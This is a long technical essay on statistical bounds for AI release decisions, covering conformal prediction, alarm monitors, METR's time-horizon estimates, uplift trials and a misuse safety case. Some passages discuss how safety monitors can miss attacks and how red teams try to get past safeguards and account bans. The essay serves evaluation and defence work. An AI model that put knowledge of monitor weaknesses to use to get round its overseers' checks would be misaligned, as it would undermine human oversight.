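A larger problem is that models improve over time, so they aren't exchangeable. Suppose nine successive models scored 10%, 15%, 20% and so on up to 50%. If the developer ranks the raw scores, the 90% upper bound for the tenth model is 50%. But the tenth model will probably score about 55%, and a bound computed this way will be too low for every new model as long as the trend continues.

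The developer can remove the trend by forecasting that each model will score five points more than the last and ranking the errors of those forecasts. This works if progress is steady. If past errors were all within two points and the next model gains ten points instead of five, the bound is three points too low. Anthropic reported a faster pace of improvement for Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that such changes do happen, and a developer most needs the bound to hold when they do.

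The developer could get more cases by adding other companies' models, but it would then have to argue that its next model is no more likely than the others to be the outlier. That is hard to believe if the next model is meant to be the best in the world.

#### Adjustments for drift

Statisticians have adapted the method to data that change over time. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) keeps the ordinary procedure and lowers the guaranteed coverage to 1 − α − η, where η is a penalty for the departure from exchangeability. If η is 5 percentage points, a nominal 95% bound guarantees 90% coverage. The penalty is small for some kinds of dependent data, but a developer can calculate it only by assuming something about how the data change.

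*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives each past error a weight, so recent cases can count for more. Coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most a weighted average of how much the distribution of errors would change if the new case swapped places with each old one. Giving old cases less weight reduces this possible shortfall when they are the least similar to the new case, but it also shrinks the effective sample. If the new case has a weight of 1, the weights of the past cases must add up to at least 19 for a finite 95% bound. If the latest past case has a weight of 1 and each earlier one has 10% less weight than the case after it, the total stays below 10 however long the record is, so a finite 95% bound is impossible.

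Online methods, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover, widen the bound after each miss and narrow it after each success. They can keep the long-run miss rate near α for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. In a standard version that starts at a 5% miss rate and adjusts it in steps of 0.05, the average miss rate after T forecasts is guaranteed only to be within 20/T of the target. With one forecast per release, this guarantees nothing after ten releases and takes 400 to come within five percentage points. It also allows a miss on any particular release, including the most dangerous one.

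No frontier developer is publicly known to have based a release decision on a conformal bound, though some may have tried it in unpublished analysis. The method is of little use for forecasting the next model, because there are so few past models. It is better suited to predictions about individual requests or outputs, where a developer may have thousands of past cases.

### Average coverage and dangerous cases

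Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all cases. If 5% of requests to a model are dangerous, a method could be right about every harmless request, wrong about every dangerous one, and still have 95% coverage.

A developer can fix this by ranking dangerous cases only against other dangerous cases, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. If the developer can't tell in advance which cases are dangerous, it can test each possible label separately, keeping "dangerous" in the prediction set unless the new case looks unusual compared with past dangerous ones. The sample limit then applies to each group, so with fewer than 19 past dangerous cases, every 95% set includes "dangerous" and the developer can't clear any case as safe.

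Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the stronger guarantee of 95% coverage for every individual case, given its features, isn't achievable in a useful form when the features vary continuously. Any method that guaranteed it for every possible distribution would produce intervals of infinite average width for a numerical outcome, because the danger might jump at exactly the new case's features and no past case has those exact features to show whether it does. Developers therefore have to choose broad groups in advance and collect enough cases in each.

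#### Coverage after drawing the calibration set

The 95% coverage is also an average over the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. A release decision uses only one of them, and if the largest errors in that set happen to be small, the bound's coverage can fall below 95%. With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the actual coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1), provided that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the first parameter is a whole number, and there are no ties.

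With 19 past cases and α = 5%, there is a 38% chance that the true coverage is below 95% and a 14% chance that it is below 90%. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that its own bound has at least 95% coverage needs about three times as many cases. With 999 cases, the standard deviation of the true coverage is 0.7 percentage points.

| Coverage | Cases for a finite bound | Cases for 95% confidence in that coverage |
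|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last column matches the numbers of clean tests needed to bound a failure rate at 5%, 1% or 0.1%, because the two calculations are the same. At 1%, for example, the chance that a system with that failure rate passes n tests in a row is 0.99^n, and so is the chance that all n past errors fall in the lowest 99% of the distribution.

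Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, warn against treating the two methods as the same. They criticise several papers on robots and control systems that used training-conditional conformal prediction to bound a failure rate. When the score only records pass or fail, the prediction set contains either "pass" alone or both outcomes. A set with both outcomes is always right, so it counts towards the guarantee even though it gives no information about the system.

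For example, suppose a developer runs 299 tests and removes "fail" from the prediction set only if the model passes them all. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the set will contain the next result at least 99% of the time. If the model fails 2% of the time, the developer will remove "fail" in only 0.24% of attempts, and the set will then have 98% coverage. The guarantee still holds because the set contains both outcomes in all the other attempts. Coppola and Mazo, who use a similar example with two tests, conclude that the method can't provide a valid confidence interval for the failure rate. They also reject one paper's claim that the method reduces to the Clopper–Pearson bound.

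They are right that the confidence level doesn't apply to a single informative result, and that a developer can't simply choose the levels after seeing the data. But their conclusion seems too strong for a release gate fixed in advance. Clearing a model only when the set excludes "fail" is the same rule as requiring 299 clean tests, with the same 5% limit on false clearances. Conformal prediction therefore needs just as many tests as the binomial bound, which is easier to interpret, so there is little reason to use anything but the binomial bound for a pass-or-fail rate.

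### Prediction sets for language models

Prediction sets for language models can have good coverage and still be too large to use. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) calibrated sets for a model's next token on 3,000 examples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the right token 91.2% of the time, but they averaged 847 tokens, with a median of 612, and the paper calls them uninformative. Calibration had set the cut-off so high that the tokens in each set held over 98% of the model's probability. The paper proposes restricting the vocabulary first. If the restricted vocabulary contains the right token a fraction p of the time, the guaranteed coverage is (1 − α) × p, where 1 − α is the target coverage.

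Conformal prediction is difficult to apply to whole answers because nobody can list all the possible ones. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, had models rephrase each question in several ways, sampled answers to each version, grouped answers with similar meanings, and built prediction sets from the groups. If no sampled answer is right, the set can't contain the right answer at any cut-off. When the right answer appears among the samples for only 40% of questions, coverage can't exceed 40%, whatever the target.

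Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the right answer would appear among the samples. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, average coverage was 65% overall and 74% for the questions the classifier selected. The 74% depends partly on the classifier, because if a fifth of the selected questions have no right answer among the samples, coverage for that group is at most 80%. Weighting the sets by the type of uncertainty gave about the same average size as a simpler version.

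Dangerous-capability tests have the same limitation when testers fail to elicit a capability the model has. Recalibrating on the outputs they obtained can't account for behaviour that never appeared in those outputs.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated a standard conformal method on long answers to questions about inventions and landmarks together. The method met its coverage target on average but not within each category. A version that adapted to the prompt also met the target on average and came much closer to it within each category.

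### Warning systems

A developer can also use conformal prediction after release, to decide when a monitor should raise an alarm. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) developed such a method for robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. It converts a prediction of what will happen next into a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. The designers collect past cases that turned out to be unsafe, and the new score is ranked among theirs. The monitor raises an alarm unless the new case looks safer than nearly all of them.

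With 50 past unsafe cases and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the system gives no warning only when at least 49 of the 50 had lower safety scores than the new case. If the new case is unsafe, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions, and only the top two result in no warning. The chance of a miss is therefore 2/51, or 3.9%. This guarantee holds however common unsafe cases are, because the ranking includes only unsafe cases, but it requires new unsafe cases to resemble the old ones.

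Luo and colleagues tested the method on two driving datasets, one with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore and the other with about 16,000 scenes from Lyft. They took one trajectory from each scene, because trajectories in the same scene are related, and used an existing program to predict where other vehicles would go. With around 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration, the miss rate stayed within its theoretical limit on both datasets. On the first dataset, the system gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe cases.

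They also tested a robot gripper on synthetic objects, using a neural network's estimate of whether each grasp would succeed. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms for 11% of successful ones. With a permitted rate of 10%, it missed 10% and false alarms fell to 4%. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms for 90 to 95% of successful grasps.

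The paper says that its approach needs a number of unsafe cases proportional to 1/ε for a miss rate of ε, while standard statistical learning needs 1/ε². This comparison overstates the advantage because the standard formula it uses is loose. That formula would need about 600 unsafe cases for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, even with no observed misses, but a developer can get the same assurance by setting the cut-off at the highest score among 59 independent unsafe cases. The conformal method can work with 19 because it guarantees the 5% miss rate only on average over calibration sets.

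Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may suit an individual driver better than a company with a large fleet, because it limits the chance of a miss in each case but not the chance of many misses together. An AI developer is in the same position as the company, since one monitor may check millions of conversations and a single way around it could work in all of them. Miss rates in the Lyft data varied little across 100 random splits, which is reassuring about ordinary driving but isn't evidence about attackers who share their methods.

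Later work tries to keep such systems accurate when conditions change. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predicted whether robots that steer from camera images would stay safe. They adapted the component that judges safety to new conditions without labelled examples, which substantially reduced its false positives. A developer would still need labelled unsafe cases from those conditions to measure the miss rate directly.

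#### A floor on false alarms

Luo and colleagues also proved that a very low miss rate can force a warning system to raise alarms almost constantly. If the system uses only the rank of the new score among T unsafe cases, and its miss rate must be at most ε for any distribution, its false alarm rate is at least

1 − (1 + T)ε

To be useful, the system must raise no alarm for at least one of the T + 1 possible ranks of a new case among T past cases. An unsafe case has that rank with probability 1/(T + 1), so with 50 past cases the miss rate is at least 1/51, or about 2%. A lower miss rate requires the system to sometimes raise an alarm regardless of rank. For a miss rate of 0.1%, it can follow the ranking at most 51 × 0.001 = 5.1% of the time and must raise an alarm the other 94.9%, however safe the case looks.

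The floor on the false alarm rate is 49% at a permitted miss rate of 1%, and it disappears at 2%. A developer needs 999 unsafe cases to remove the floor at 0.1%. If the monitor blocks every output that triggers an alarm, a 94.9% false alarm rate is close to withholding the model.

The authors suspect that the same floor applies to every rule with a guarantee of this kind, but they proved it only for rules based on ranks. A developer could try to get below it by modelling how the safety scores of unsafe cases are distributed, much as Jones and colleagues extended a straight line through their highest scores. The miss rate would then depend on the modelled distribution being right. A developer could also create more unsafe cases through red-teaming. That helps only if real attacks are exchangeable with the red team's, and they may not be, because real attackers have strong reasons to try something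 different.

### Limiting average harm

A miss rate treats every miss as equally bad. Conformal risk control extends the ranking argument to losses of different sizes, provided that the loss never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. For example, a developer could rate the harm from each output that a monitor lets through on a scale from 0 to B. It would then choose the least cautious setting for which the average loss on n past cases is at most

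α − (B − α)/n

The expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most α. The small deduction allows for the new case having the worst possible loss.

With B = 1 and α = 0.1%, the limit is zero at 999 past cases, so the monitor must have let no harm through in any of them. With fewer cases, no setting can qualify on the data alone. If another safeguard caps the harm from any output at a tenth of the maximum, 99 cases are enough. Unusually, limiting the worst outcome here directly reduces the evidence needed. But the guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets, and a low average loss can include a rare catastrophe if the loss scale gives it too little weight.

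Learn then Test, a method from 2021, gives a guarantee for the calibration set that the developer drew. For each candidate setting of the monitor, the developer tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit, and keeps only the settings for which the hypothesis is rejected after correcting for the number of tests. With 95% confidence, every setting kept is within the limit. Unlike conformal risk control, the method doesn't require the loss to fall steadily as the monitor becomes stricter, but it does require the cases to be independent draws.

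With ten candidate settings and a failure limit of 1%, the Bonferroni correction again raises the requirement from 299 clean cases to 528. The developer can avoid this by testing the settings in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the strictest, and stopping at the first one that doesn't pass. For a release gate, the stronger guarantee is worth the extra cases, because the developer will use one calibrated monitor for the whole deployment.

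### Which decision-makers need prediction sets

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) found in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that whether a decision-maker should want a prediction set or a probability depends on their goal. Someone who wants the best average result does best with calibrated probabilities, choosing the action with the highest expected value as if the forecast were correct. Prediction sets suit someone who wants the highest value that an action will reach with probability 1 − α, a measure called value at risk in finance. The best rule for this person is to choose the action whose worst result across all outcomes in the set is least bad.

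The paper's main example uses chest X-rays. Taking no action is worth 10 points if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient has COVID-19, while further testing is worth 4 if the patient is healthy and 8 if the patient has COVID-19. If the prediction set contains both possibilities, the worst-case rule leads to testing, because its lowest value is 4 rather than 0. But if the patient has a 20% chance of having COVID-19 and an 80% chance of being healthy, taking no action has the higher expected value, 8 points against 4.8.

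In the experiment, the rule based on expected value had the highest average value but took no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced this to below 10% with α = 2%, and average value fell by less than 5%. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, the method cut bad recommendations by 75% and average value by 15%.

The method also outperformed ordinary conformal sets, because it selects outcomes by their effect on the decision. A large set can be useful if one action, such as adding safeguards, is acceptable for every outcome in it, while a much smaller set can be useless if it contains two outcomes that require opposite actions.

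Value at risk ignores how bad the excluded outcomes are, which makes it risky for release decisions. Suppose a model has a 4% probability of being dangerous, and the losses are again 99 for a false clearance and 1 for a false hold. With α = 5%, value at risk favors release, because releasing the model has a 96% probability of a good result. But the expected loss is 3.96 for releasing and 0.96 for holding, so value at risk is less cautious here than minimizing expected loss, even though it is meant to be risk-averse. The two rules agree if the developer sets α at 1%, the cut-off that these losses imply. However, a 99% prediction set with guaranteed coverage for dangerous models can exclude "dangerous" only if the developer has at least 99 past models known to be dangerous.

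## Estimating dangerous capability with resampling and ensembles

A conformal bound on a new model's capability requires results from many past models. A developer with only one model and one set of tasks can instead get an interval by resampling, drawing new sets of tasks from the original set and checking how much the estimate varies across them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, uses this method for its time horizons, one of the best-known measures of what AI models can do.

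A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks matter for safety because a model that can finish long projects in these fields might carry out a cyberattack, or do AI research, with little human help.

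### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's suite in early 2026 had 228 tasks in about 80 families, each containing between one and 20 similar tasks. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the rest, it relied mainly on expert estimates. A model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

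chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task instead of 16 times.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that β, the curve predicts an 82% success rate on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

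Which success rate matters depends on the threat. If one failed task makes a whole project fail, the horizon at a success rate of 80% or higher is more relevant. An attacker who can keep trying may accept a 10% chance of success, and the 10% horizon on the same curve is about 470 hours. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so that figure is almost entirely extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon either, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

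### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR gets its intervals from a hierarchical bootstrap. It resamples the 80 or so task families with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then resamples tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, refits the curve, and records the new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons gives the 95% interval.

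METR draws whole families first because a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others. Attempts at the same task also tend to have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has an even chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, attempts at the same task have a correlation of two thirds, and eight attempts at one task carry as much information as 1.4 attempts at different tasks. Increasing the attempts per task from eight to an unlimited number would make the interval for GPT-5's success rate on these tasks only about 3% narrower, while doubling the number of tasks would make it 29% narrower.

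The bootstrap is also less reliable when there are few separate groups, as Qiu found with maths templates. METR has about 80 task families, but few contain long tasks, and for a strong model those few determine the upper end of the interval.

Resampling can't reveal a mistake in the analysis itself, because every resample goes through the same analysis. Until March 2026, METR's code penalized steep curves too strongly, which made the curves too shallow and raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. Correcting the error lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

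### Why the upper end widens

METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 on its first suite and the other two models in this table on a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 5 to 66 h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |

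To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. A weak model fails many tasks, but a strong one may fail only a few of the longest. Suppose a model's failures on long tasks all come from two of the 80 families. About 13% of bootstrap resamples will contain neither family. In those resamples, only the model's occasional failures on short tasks limit the fitted horizon, which can be enormous. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of resamples exceed, so those resamples determine it. If the failures came from four families, only 1.7% of resamples would miss them all.

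Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, a shortage that the news site tokenfeed pointed out when METR measured Mythos Preview. The upper ends, 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 55 hours for Mythos Preview, are both at least about twice the length of the longest task, so they depend on the shape of the curve beyond the data.

METR didn't think the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 reflected the model's real ability, and attributed it to the lack of long tasks. Based on its experience using the model, METR said it would be surprised if the true horizon were above 20 hours. That judgement is sensible, but the bootstrap's 95% confidence level doesn't apply to it.

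Relative to the estimate, the interval for Mythos Preview is the narrowest in the table, although it is the one METR trusts least. METR described the estimate as "at the upper end of what we can measure", as The Decoder reported, and now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval may be narrow because Mythos Preview seldom fails easy tasks. The fitted curve is then steep and falls to 50% just beyond the longest tasks tested, even if the model's real success rate falls much more slowly. A narrow interval can therefore reflect the assumed shape of the curve more than the data.

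If a developer had set a threshold of 40 hours, about a working week, Opus 4.5 would be below it, and the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would be undecided. With a threshold of four hours, Opus 4.6 would be above it despite having the widest interval of the three. The saturated suite could still show that a model had crossed a low threshold, but it was much less able to show that a model was below a high one. Under a rule that requires proof of safety, more and more models would be held back because the suite lacked harder tasks.

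### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble is a group of models fitted to the same problem. Analysts often treat the spread of the models' answers as a measure of uncertainty, but it reflects only errors that differ between models. If they all use the same data, a flaw in the data moves every answer in the same direction and adds nothing to the spread.

For example, suppose each of ten models makes errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.75. The models' answers will typically have a standard deviation of only 0.5. Averaging them only reduces the standard deviation of the error to about 0.88, because it can't remove the error the models share. A 95% interval based on the spread of the answers would contain the truth about 73% of the time. An analyst who treated the answers as ten independent measurements would get a much narrower interval that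 contained the truth only 28% of the time.

#### Alternative curves for Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of different ways to fit its data. One gave every model the same slope. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, because even a strong model occasionally fails an easy task. Several averaged success rates over tasks of similar length instead of using a formula. For Opus 4.6, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% horizon and two at the 80% horizon, and most fell inside the bootstrap intervals.

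Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon because of how the standard curve handles failures on the shortest tasks. It predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so even a few failures carry a large penalty in the fit, which flattens the curve and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Switching to one of the alternatives would therefore tend to make a model look less dangerous by the 50% horizon and more dangerous by the 80% horizon, so a developer should choose the measure before seeing the results.

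METR also checked how well each curve predicted results for a family it had left out of the fit. The curve with a common slope, which puts the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours, predicted best. That is a good reason to prefer it within the range of the suite, but it doesn't show which curve is right for 60-hour tasks, because the suite had none to leave out.

These fits put the horizon between about eight and 12 hours, while the bootstrap interval ran from five to 66. The fits understate the uncertainty because they all used the same tasks, and the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Excluding the tasks METR had made public cut the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those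 tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

#### Noise in the human times

All the fits also use the same human completion times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by professionals are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than measured or estimated, since the largest values in noisy data tend to be too high, and this would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

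METR tried to remove this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how much the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Before the correction, four of the curves gave Opus 4.6 horizons from a little over 8 hours to 12 hours. Afterwards, all four were between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. This close agreement is misleading because all four relied on the same uncertain correction. METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%, so the horizon from the standard curve could be anywhere from about 5 to 12 hours.

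#### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble applies the same idea to neural networks. For example, a developer might train several copies of a monitor that estimates how dangerous a request is, each from a different random starting point, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The copies usually have the same design and training data, so they can confidently make the same mistake on a kind of attack that the data didn't include.

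The developer can correct the width of the intervals with conformal prediction. This involves dividing each past error by the ensemble's spread for that case, then multiplying the spread for each new case by a quantile of those ratios. The resulting intervals have the right average coverage if new cases are exchangeable with the old ones. The raw spread then only has to be larger for harder cases, and doesn't need to be calibrated.

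### Reanalyses of the time horizon data

Later analysts relaxed some of the assumptions behind METR's curve. METR's bootstrap leaves out the uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through to the final intervals, which became only 14% wider. This is unsurprising because independent errors largely cancel across many tasks.

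Errors that affect all the tasks don't cancel out. If METR's professionals were systematically faster or slower than the people they are meant to represent, by as much as one professional typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, and the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 would become about five or 28 hours. ErnestScribbler also took account of failed human attempts, which METR ignores when it averages the times. People who fail a task would presumably have needed longer to finish it, so this correction increases the estimated task lengths and raises horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's correction for noise lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6 by a similar amount. Each correction is defensible, but making only one could give an estimate further from the truth than METR's original figure.

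The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the tasks are really twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

The data is therefore better suited to estimating roughly when a developer's models will reach a threshold than to deciding whether a particular model has reached it. If the threshold is a fixed number of hours, a factor of 2.3 can easily put a model on the wrong side of it, but the same error matters less when estimating a date. Horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that pace, a factor of 2.3 corresponds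 to about four months of progress, and the whole interval for Opus 4.6, from five to 66 hours, to about 13 months.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether the time humans take on a task is a good scale for its difficulty for AI. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian allowed a nonlinear relationship and used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is from who answers it correctly. On the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

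Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's. The flat stretch mostly affects older models, whose horizons were in that range, so it is more of a problem for long-term trends than for a frontier model's current horizon. A better curve also can't make up for the lack of long tasks. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon, especially as suites add longer tasks, so that readers can check whether the scale still works.

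### When the tasks run out

In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) wrote that even its expanded suite was nearly saturated. By June, it could no longer set an upper bound on the strongest models' abilities. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to provide a quick upper bound. If the model had failed most of them, METR could have concluded that its abilities were below the level the tasks required. Instead, the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR reported that it would need more hard tasks to find an upper bound.

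METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. The results also fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied some further evidence. These are reasonable grounds for a judgement, but METR stated no probability, so the conclusion's calibration would be hard to check.

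METR's next assessments relied more heavily on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and added a few tests of its own over ten business days. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final versions. Evaluators can use information from inside the company to answer questions that they can't answer with a saturated suite, but errors in that information are harder for outsiders to estimate than sampling error.

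#### The November 2026 suite

METR updated its task suite in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the new measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

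Adding longer tasks can lower the upper end of an interval if models fail some of them. In the earlier example, a model's failures on long tasks came from two of 80 families, and 13% of resamples missed both. If METR added ten families of longer tasks that the model also failed, only about three resamples in a million would miss all twelve. The upper end would then depend on observed failures instead of the tail of a formula.

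However, the lengths of the new tasks become more important. Few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them, and expert estimates are noisier than measured times. If experts estimate all the longest tasks at twice their true length, the bootstrap could give a narrow interval around a horizon that is much too high. It would help if METR reported how much the horizon changes when those estimates are varied.

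Open-ended tasks also need people to judge the results. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. A single judgment like this isn't enough to determine the task length at which a model starts to fail. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

#### From benchmarks to real work

Even a good upper bound on a time horizon applies only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR argued that this makes the bound conservative, because agents had rarely done as well in real settings as on benchmarks. METR therefore treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world capability and compared them with the level each threat would require.

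Evidence from inside AI companies supports this for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison converts another capability index into time horizons, so the exact ratios aren't very reliable, but conversion errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

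It would be riskier to apply the same discount to every threat. Much office work is messy and depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, whereas an attacker trying to break into a computer can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. METR's tasks may be more like that kind of attack than like a typical research project. The discount also doesn't help with a model like Mythos 5, which had no benchmark upper bound.

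### Measuring how much a model helps people

Time horizons measure what a model can do by itself. A developer worried about biological weapons also needs to know how much the model would help a person, which a randomised trial measures most directly. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

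"No significant difference" means that the data were compatible with no effect, but they may also have been compatible with a large one. Suppose that in a trial of this size, half of the participants have AI help and 10% of each group complete the tasks. The estimated effect is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −9.5 to +9.5 percentage points. At the upper end, AI help would nearly double the completion rate.

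The same trial would also often miss a real effect. If AI help doubled the completion rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 153 people would have about a 42% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 400 people. A rule that treats a non-significant result as a pass would therefore favour developers who run smaller trials, as do other rules that require proof of danger.

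To show that a model gives no meaningful uplift, researchers need an upper bound on the uplift that is below a threshold they set beforehand. If the model has no effect and 10% of people succeed without it, a trial with 153 people has about a two-in-three chance of ruling out an increase of 10 percentage points. An 80% chance of ruling out a five-point increase would require about 890 people.

The smallest increase that matters may be lower still if the task is very dangerous. When only 1% of novices succeed unaided, a one-percentage-point increase doubles the number of people who can do the task, and a trial would need around 2,400 participants to rule out an increase of that size. Few laboratories could run such a trial before every release. Researchers could learn more from each participant by recording how many steps they complete, since partial progress is much more common than full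 success. They would need evidence that progress on the early steps predicts success on the whole task.

An upper bound from a trial also applies only to the models and people in it. A newer model may give better advice, and a trained biologist may be able to use advice that a novice can't. A developer that relies on an old trial for a new release has to argue that neither difference matters, and the trial's confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty in that argument.

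## Combining bounds and expert judgement in a safety case

A release decision is about harm, which no single test measures. To estimate harm from a test result, a developer also has to know how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would do. A safety case sets out how such quantities support the claim that a model is acceptably safe. Each quantity has its own uncertainty, and for some the only evidence is expert judgement.

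### From safeguard tests to a risk estimate

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) built a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where some of them work, explains the purpose in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*: a safeguard test can guide a decision only if the developer knows which result corresponds to an acceptable level of risk.

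In the example, experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need answered. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards and obtain the answers, and the developer records how long each member takes. Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer instead adds the delay that a ban would have caused. A second red team measures this delay by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

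The next step converts this delay into a change in the attackers' chance of success. Suppose a novice needs 300 answers, at ten a day, to reach a 20% chance of success. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice reaches 20% only after 90 days, and many novices will have given up by then. Averaging the chance of success over the time that attackers are willing to spend gives the risk:

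risk = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

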